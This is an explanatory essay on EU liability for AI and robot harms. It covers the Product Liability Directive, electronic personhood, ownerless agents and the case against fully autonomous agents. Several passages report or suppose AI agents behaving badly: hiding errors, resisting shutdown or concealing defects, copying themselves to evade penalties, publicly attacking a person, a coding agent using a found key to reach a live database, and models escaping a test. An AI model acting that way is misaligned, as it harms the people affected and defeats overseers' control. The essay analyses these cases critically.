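After the accident, Ines can use the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. It imposes strict liability, so she must prove that a product was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The old rules, from 1985, still govern products sold before 9 December 2026.

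The directive settles an old argument by counting software as a product, even when it runs on a remote server. An AI provider is therefore a manufacturer, and Ines can claim against the model supplier if its model was a defective component. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a business. If the robot maker had used a volunteer's free model, Ines could still claim against the robot maker under this law, but not against the volunteer.

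Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. In the introduction to the directive, the European Union explains that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". That is almost the opposite of Matthias's conclusion. (An introduction of this kind guides courts but does not bind them by itself.)

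A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software still within its control, or from a missing safety update that was within its control. A manufacturer that can send updates to a product counts as still controlling it. The robot maker therefore could not escape liability by showing that the cameras recognised people in 0.3 seconds on the day of delivery.

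Warnings are a limited defence, because a company cannot make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong, and it must allow for users who lose concentration. A line in the manual about matching colours would probably not be enough. Sparrow thought warnings might excuse a weapon's programmers, but they would not protect the robot maker.

One defence does leave room for Matthias's argument. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member countries may exclude this defence. Where it applies, much depends on how precisely a court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that this system would confuse these crates with these jackets, but engineers have known for years that vision systems can fail when people blend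 into their surroundings, and the model supplier knew that this model could. If courts accept the more general description, the defence will rarely succeed for a familiar kind of failure. It would be more useful to the maker of a general-purpose agent that did something nobody had imagined.

### Proving that the robot was defective

Ines has no access to the training data, the test results or the code. Under the directive, she must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The testimony of two colleagues who saw the arm stop late might be enough. The court can then order the companies she is suing to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that she and the judge can understand. It must limit the order to what is proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

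The court must also presume certain facts in her favour, although the companies can try to disprove them.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | The product was defective |
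| The product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row is particularly useful in cases involving neural networks. Ines has to show that the machine was probably defective and that it would be excessively difficult to explain why the network became slower at recognising people, but she does not have to provide that explanation. In the Fresno story, by contrast, the tenant had to prove carelessness.

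The disclosure rule may not help Ines obtain the robot's logs, because it applies to the defendant's evidence and the logs may be on a computer at the factory. The factory owner is not normally a manufacturer, so she would not be suing it under the directive and would need national rules to obtain them. An employer that feared a separate claim would have little reason to volunteer the logs.

### Who pays, and who recovers the money

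Ines could claim the full amount from the integrator or the robot maker, and from the model supplier if its model was defective. Whoever pays can try to recover a share from the others. The companies cannot use their contracts with one another to limit what they owe her. However, the robot maker can agree in advance not to seek a share from a small software firm.

Only her own fault could reduce the compensation the manufacturers owe her, so the factory owner's decision about the crates and the supervisor's inaction would not lower it. Under this rule, the driver's fault in the Tesla case would not have reduced the compensation Tesla owed. The directive does not, however, give victims punitive damages.

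In many EU countries, workplace accident insurance would pay Ines first, regardless of who was at fault. The directive lets an insurer that has taken over her rights bring the claim in her place. The insurer can better afford experts than she can, and it may have seen similar accidents at other factories.

The directive covers only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property that people do not use purely for work, and damage to data that they do not use for work at all. The factory could not claim for lost production. PocketOS's customers could not have claimed for their lost bookings, and Scott Shambaugh could not have claimed for damage to his reputation.

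### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover many of these other cases. It would have helped people suing under national rules that require proof of fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances they could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. Suppose an employer's AI rejected an applicant because of her age, and the employer had ignored its duty to oversee the system. She would still have had to prove the employer's fault, but perhaps not how that fault caused the rejection.

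The proposal would not have imposed strict liability. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the governments and the European Parliament. Opponents thought businesses already had enough to adapt to with the AI Act and the new product liability rules. But neither law gives the job applicant a claim for damages of this kind, because product liability does not cover discrimination alone.

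These cases now depend on national law, which the Product Liability Directive leaves in place. Whether Ines can sue the factory owner over the same mistake can therefore depend on the country. In Germany, accident insurance generally replaces an employee's right to sue the employer, unless the employer caused the accident on purpose. In Ireland, she could sue for negligence.

A common rule would have made it easier for a company to know its risks across the EU. Without one, national courts can still adapt old rules to new cases, as the Munich court did with Google's AI summaries, but victims in some countries may wait years for a court to decide whether they have a claim.

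### Can compliance replace judgement?

A company with a long list of duties may concentrate on completing it. The integrator could measure the recognition time once, file the result and never consider what would happen as the system learned. Company engineers also do much of the standards writing, because taking part requires time and expertise. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's worry about engineers judging themselves applies here.

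Compliance does not fully protect a company, though. Regulators can act against a dangerous machine even if it meets a harmonised standard, and a court can find it defective. The Product Liability Directive excuses a manufacturer only if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect, and harmonised standards are voluntary. The integrator therefore could not avoid compensating Ines merely by showing that it had followed them.

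Standards also let a small firm use what thousands of engineers have learned from accidents. They work well for stopping distances, where the physics is settled and tests are repeatable, but less well for deciding how often a vision system may fail to recognise a person, because that depends partly on how much danger workers should accept. A technical committee can describe how to measure these failures, but that doesn't justify letting it choose the acceptable number without asking the workers.

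### Oversight that exists only on paper

A factory can appoint a supervisor, issue a training certificate and install a stop button without gaining real protection. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts simple checklists with experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that the factory has a button. To find out whether supervisors would use it, somebody would have to stage late stops during ordinary shifts and count how many the supervisors noticed. This test would cost more than a checklist, and the results might not apply to a factory with a different layout or shift pattern.

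Article 14 is weakest on automation bias, since it requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. Awareness is not enough to prevent the bias when a supervisor has to watch ten machines and meet a production target. The Omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff in using AI. Companies that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but need not guarantee a particular level.

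The reply from industrial safety is that a person should not be the main protection against a fast machine. Article 14 treats oversight as particularly useful for risks that remain after other measures. In the factory, the automatic stop should protect Ines moment to moment, and the supervisor should look for trends, such as a recognition time that rises week to week. People can do this well because they have time to think. But the supervisor must know that the trend matters, and someone else in the chain may be the one who knows.

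### Knowledge that stops along the chain

The model supplier knew that matching clothes slowed the system down, but the shift supervisor was the one who most needed to know. A warning had to pass from the supplier to the robot maker, then to the integrator, the factory owner and finally the supervisor. If each party has an 80% chance of passing it on clearly, the chance that it reaches the supervisor is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. News of the late stops has to pass back through the same parties before the supplier can improve the model. This is the practical effect of what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon.

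Liability gives some of these parties a reason to share information. Because Ines can claim full compensation from the integrator, the integrator should demand test results before it buys an arm and ask its customers about unusual robot behaviour. This works less well when the integrator is small and the robot maker can refuse. Liability also does little to make the factory owner report problems, since the product liability rules do not usually apply to the owner.

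Article 25 was meant to deal with this through written agreements and the duty to disclose known failures. But it also protects trade secrets, which a supplier could use as an excuse to reveal less. The Commission does not have to carry these duties over to machinery. It could require the manufacturer of a finished machine to document the known weaknesses of every AI component, which would force integrators to ask for that information. But the Commission's new power covers health and safety requirements for the machines themselves, so it may not be able to make a model supplier provide the information.

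## Two proposals: make the machine answerable, or do not build it

The European Union's chain of duties works only if a court can find someone responsible for each part of a system. People who fear that no one will be responsible for some AI systems have made two opposite proposals. One is to give the system its own legal status, so that a victim can claim against it. The other is to stop developing systems that can escape human control.

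### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) contains the best-known proposal for legal standing. The resolution asked the European Commission to draft a law on robots. The Commission could refuse but had to give reasons, according to EU Reporter (2017).

Parliament's reasoning was close to Andreas Matthias's. It expected robots that learned from their own experience to behave in ways nobody could foresee, and thought existing rules would then fail to identify who should pay. But it noted that manufacturers, owners and users could already face strict liability, which does not depend on foresight.

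The resolution asked the Commission to study several options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a register where anyone could look up the fund behind a particular robot. The last option, for the long run, was to make at least the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" who would have to make good any damage they caused. Parliament suggested this status might apply where robots "make autonomous decisions or otherwise interact with third parties independently".

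The word "or" means that either autonomy or interaction would be enough to qualify. A robot that planned its own route through an empty warehouse might qualify, and so might one that haggled with customers. Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control or influence. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a commentary from Utrecht University, raises the question of how anyone could tell whether a computer is taking decisions. Even the Game of Life, a simulation that follows a few simple rules, arguably takes them. And no robot is free of external influence if building it counts as influence. The definition could therefore cover almost every robot or none, depending on how it is read.

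Electronic personhood would not have covered software alone, because Parliament's idea of a smart robot required at least a minor physical form. It would have excluded the OpenClaw agent whose operator never gave a name. The resolution also called it essential that humans control intelligent machines at all times, and if they did, there would be little need for electronic persons.

### The trainer's share of the liability

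For the time being, Parliament wanted responsibility to lie with "a human and not a robot". It proposed that the trainer's responsibility should grow with the robot's autonomy, its ability to learn and the length of its training.

Matthias thought that a machine's learning excused the people behind it, whereas this rule treats learning as something a person arranged. Suppose a contractor spends six months teaching a fruit-picking robot to work among people, and the robot then knocks someone off a ladder. The contractor chose what to teach it and had months to notice a dangerous habit, so it seems fair for the contractor to bear more of the loss than someone who only switched the robot on.

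The rule works less well if the robot picked up the habit later, from workers who kept stepping out of its way. Parliament warned against confusing trained skills with self-taught ones, but did not explain how a court could tell them apart. In the OpenClaw case, nobody could determine whether the operator or the agent had written the combative lines in its personality file. The rule could also discourage care, because a contractor who spent another six months removing bad habits would take on more liability.

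### The open letter and Parliament's retreat

In 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter urging the European Commission not to create electronic persons. The letter had more than 150 signatories in April (Cuddy 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*) and 257 by June (RENFORCE Blog).

The signatories rejected the claim that nobody could be liable for a self-learning robot, which they said rested partly on an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", as Gizmodo quotes them. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. A robot with the legal status of a human being would hold human rights, such as a right to dignity. The company model would not work either, because human beings represent and direct a company, according to UP' Magazine's report of the letter.

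Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* suggests that the critics took electronic personhood more seriously than Parliament did, since Parliament wanted to start a discussion about liability rather than present it as the best solution.

The Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also rejected the idea, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). It accepts that a legal person could in theory have obligations and no rights, which weakens the letter's point about human rights. Its objection is that a robot needs assets before it can pay anyone. If a driverless car were liable for its own crashes, somebody would have to insure it or give it money. If the money ran out, victims would pursue whoever benefited from the car. If there was always enough, victims would receive what existing law already gives them, so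 the car's personhood would be a formality.

The experts preferred strict liability for the "operator", the person who benefits from using a technology and controls its risks, at least for machines that can seriously hurt people in public places. A car might have two operators, an owner who decides where it goes and a company that keeps updating its software. The operator with more control over the risk would be liable.

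By October 2020 the European Parliament had changed its mind. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) calls legal personality for AI unnecessary because the harm is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". Even if nobody could trace a harmful act to a particular human decision, the people who created, maintained or controlled the risk could still be liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also places liability on companies rather than machines.

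### Accountable but not responsible

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a machine could be accountable without being a person or deserving blame. In their view, an agent is accountable for a good or bad act if it is the source of that act. Responsibility also requires things such as intentions and an understanding of what the act means. In their example, a search-and-rescue dog is the source of something good when it finds a missing person, but it is not morally responsible for the rescue because it is playing a game.

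People can respond to a harmful artificial agent without deciding whether it is guilty. Floridi and Sanders suggested correcting it, disconnecting it from the network, or deleting it without a backup. They hoped this would also make people less likely to insist on blaming a human for every harm.

Their approach has a practical advantage because people can stop a dangerous agent before they know who built or ran it, as GitHub could have done with the OpenClaw agent.

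But correcting or deleting an agent is not accountability in Mark Bovens's sense. An agent's account of what it did is unreliable, and nothing suggests that today's agents experience deletion as a penalty. Engineers also repair or scrap faulty lifts, and nobody thinks this holds the lift accountable. If people call this accountability, a company could announce that it had deleted the agent responsible and hope to avoid further questions. The company is still not excused under Floridi and Sanders's argument, since an act can have more than one source, but their argument provides no way to compensate the victim.

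### Agents with no findable owner

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, revive the idea of legal standing for a narrower purpose. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart, as it does when it lets a company own property. They think the useful question is which duties to attach to which systems, rather than whether an AI is really a person.

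The main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it harms somebody. Other agents might have living owners who hide behind shell companies, or run on code from volunteers around the world.

Leibo and colleagues take their solution from maritime law. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hard to identify, the victim can sue the ship itself. A court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim if the owner does not settle. In the same way, a court could take an ownerless agent's money or "arrest" its software. Each agent would need a lasting identity, so agents would have to register and perhaps deposit money. The companies that run the underlying models are few and easy to find, and they could refuse to serve unregistered agents. However, they could not refuse an agent that ran on a freely downloadable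 model.

A simpler rule would require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues think this would not be enough, partly because a sponsor could deny having controlled or foreseen what the agent did. That reason is weak, since strict liability would make the sponsor pay anyway. A stronger objection is that sponsors can die or disappear, but the law could require whoever hosts the agent to switch it off when its sponsor is gone.

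Switching off an autonomous agent could do damage if many people depended on it. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that directs financial transactions or manages an important supply chain. A court would then need the power to keep the agent running under supervision and use its money to pay claims, much as it appoints an administrator for a failing company. But the court would need a clear legal basis for controlling property that nobody claimed.

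### Can a machine be deterred?

A fine is supposed to prevent harm as well as pay for it. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that AI systems with property could be deterred because they would have something to lose. DeBardeleben doubts that this would work with today's systems, because a system can predict a penalty without caring about it. An agent running physics simulations might predict that hiding an error would cause trouble later, and still hide it if its task rewarded finishing the run.

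Developers could try to make an agent fear punishment by making it care about its money or its survival. DeBardeleben warns that such an agent might resist being shut down or hide its defects to keep its authority. It could therefore be harder to control than an agent that doesn't fear punishment.

An agent could also escape a penalty by copying itself under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to abandoning a company with debts and starting another. They suggest recording which agent created which, so that a copy could inherit its predecessor's bad reputation. That would work only where other businesses checked the records.

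### Hiding behind the machine

Legal standing for agents could also protect their owners. Leibo and colleagues describe a Roman arrangement, the *peculium*, in which a slave owner set aside a fund for a slave to trade with and was liable only up to its value. They suggest something similar for AI agents, with registered capital or insurance to cover any damage the agents cause.

Suppose a company gives a trading agent a fund of $100,000. The agent earns the company $2 million and then causes other people to lose $1 million. If only the fund is liable, the victims recover $100,000 and bear the other $900,000, while the company keeps its $2 million. A law could require a fund of $1 million, but the victims would then recover no more than they would from a company that was strictly liable and able to pay. The larger fund would be useful if the company might disappear, but the law could require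 it without making the agent a legal person.

Companies are also legal persons that limit their owners' losses, and supporters of electronic personhood can point to them in reply. But a company acts through people who can lose their jobs, investments or freedom. Courts can also sometimes set the company aside and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies expects that victims would try to pierce an "electronic veil" in the same way. The owner would then either have to pay after all or, if the victims failed, avoid paying through electronic personhood.

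Suing a ship works partly because its owner usually wants it back, and because a ship is expensive, cannot copy itself and must eventually enter a port. An AI agent may differ in all these ways. Scott Shambaugh would have gained little from suing the agent that attacked him, because it had no known money to take.

Separate legal standing therefore seems useful only for an agent that holds money and has no owner who can be found. In other cases, it would add a defendant that cannot be deterred and might protect a person or company that liability could deter.

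### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should stop short of building such agents, so that nobody would need to sue an ownerless one. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into the following year. Their scale measures how much of a program's behaviour the AI model determines, whereas the scale by Feng and colleagues measures what is left for the user to do.

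| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths to follow | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Which functions exist |
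| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, if the code can override their limits |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, surveys and product marketing, and considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values. They found that autonomy could bring both benefits and risks for some of these values, including efficiency and helpfulness. An agent saves its user time if it is accurate, but somebody has to find and fix any mistakes it makes.

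They think that autonomy mainly increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. Steps that look harmless one at a time can combine to cause damage, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. An agent with access to both private calls and social media could publish intimate details without consent. Outsiders could also hijack an agent to steal information. At the four lower levels of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around those blocks in ways the developers never considered. People may also stop checking an agent that is usually right, which makes its remaining errors more dangerous.

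Mitchell and colleagues make an argument about how harm could happen, but they did not measure how often it does or compare accident rates at different levels of autonomy. Their point about security was later supported when OpenAI's models escaped from a test through a previously unknown flaw.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. They want developers to keep some human control, with reliable ways to override an agent and tests to confirm that it cannot exceed its limits. Some companies hope to build artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities. Mitchell and colleagues say that it should not have full autonomy either, even if it could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, as supporters argue.

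They give the example of a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. Those people could check the alarm against independent information and had the authority to call off the response. A person who sees only an agent's own summary of its plan has much less information with which to judge it.

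### Control in name only

That difference raises a serious objection to partial autonomy. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The supervisor will see about one harmful request every five days, after approving hundreds of good ones. The research on automation complacency suggests that many supervisors will miss it. Those who do have control in name only, and could easily become moral crumple zones.

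Partial autonomy can also make it harder to tell who did what. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) argues that the contributions of an agent and its user can become impossible to separate, because each responds to what the other has done. It would be easier to say whose work the result was if the agent had no autonomy or complete autonomy. But the law can name a responsible party in advance, as the UK does for self-driving cars, without working out each contribution. Partial autonomy may also prevent some of the harm, which matters more to a victim than a clear record of who caused it.

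### The cost of oversight

Human control also takes time. If each of the 200 approvals took 30 seconds, the supervisor would spend 100 minutes a day on them, which might cancel much of the benefit of using the agent. Waiting for approval would also delay work the agent could otherwise finish overnight. In some jobs, such as blocking a cyberattack, a correct decision may be useless if it comes a minute late.

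Developers can reduce the time spent on approvals by having the agent ask only when an action is hard to reverse or affects outsiders. If five of the 200 requests were of this kind, the supervisor would need two and a half minutes a day and would have a better reason to read each one. For a job that cannot wait, a person could set limits beforehand, such as letting the agent disconnect a computer but not erase it. Both arrangements are consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' position, which does not require a human to approve every step. They also keep most of the benefit of autonomy, provided the software can recognise which actions are hard to reverse.

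### Competitors who do not hold back

A developer that limits its agents may lose customers to one that does not. Robert Sparrow expected armed forces to give up human approval for a similar reason. Mitchell and colleagues call for technical and policy measures to maintain human oversight but do not explain how to get every developer to accept them.

A law could apply the same limits to everyone who sells agents in a country. Governments have already restricted powerful models in other ways. DeBardeleben recounts that when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, the company briefly suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. But a national law does not bind developers abroad and is hard to enforce against people who run free software at home, which makes a complete ban less likely to work. Limits on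 the largest sellers could still help, since most people use products from companies that regulators can find.

### The agents on sale in late 2026

In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had so far refrained from releasing agents that made purchases on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it.

That restraint did not last, and companies have since released agents that can shop for their users. In Mitchell and colleagues' terms, this increases the risk. But users still choose which accounts such an agent can use, so it does not clearly meet the definition of full autonomy.

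Coding agents are harder to classify. They routinely write and run new code, which puts them at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. But the written definition of full autonomy adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a test copy of a service would therefore be acceptable if the confinement worked. The confinement failed at PocketOS because the agent found a key that also gave access to the live database.

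Writing code may also be the wrong criterion. The OpenClaw agent needed only permission to publish in order to attack Shambaugh, and an agent can empty a bank account with an ordinary payment tool. A rule based on what an agent can do to other people, and whether anyone can undo it, would cover both cases. It would leave most agents on the market but require a person to approve a large payment, a public accusation or the deletion of a database. Companies that sell agents could build this rule into their products, but people who run free software such as OpenClaw could remove it, so platforms would still have to enforce it for those agents.
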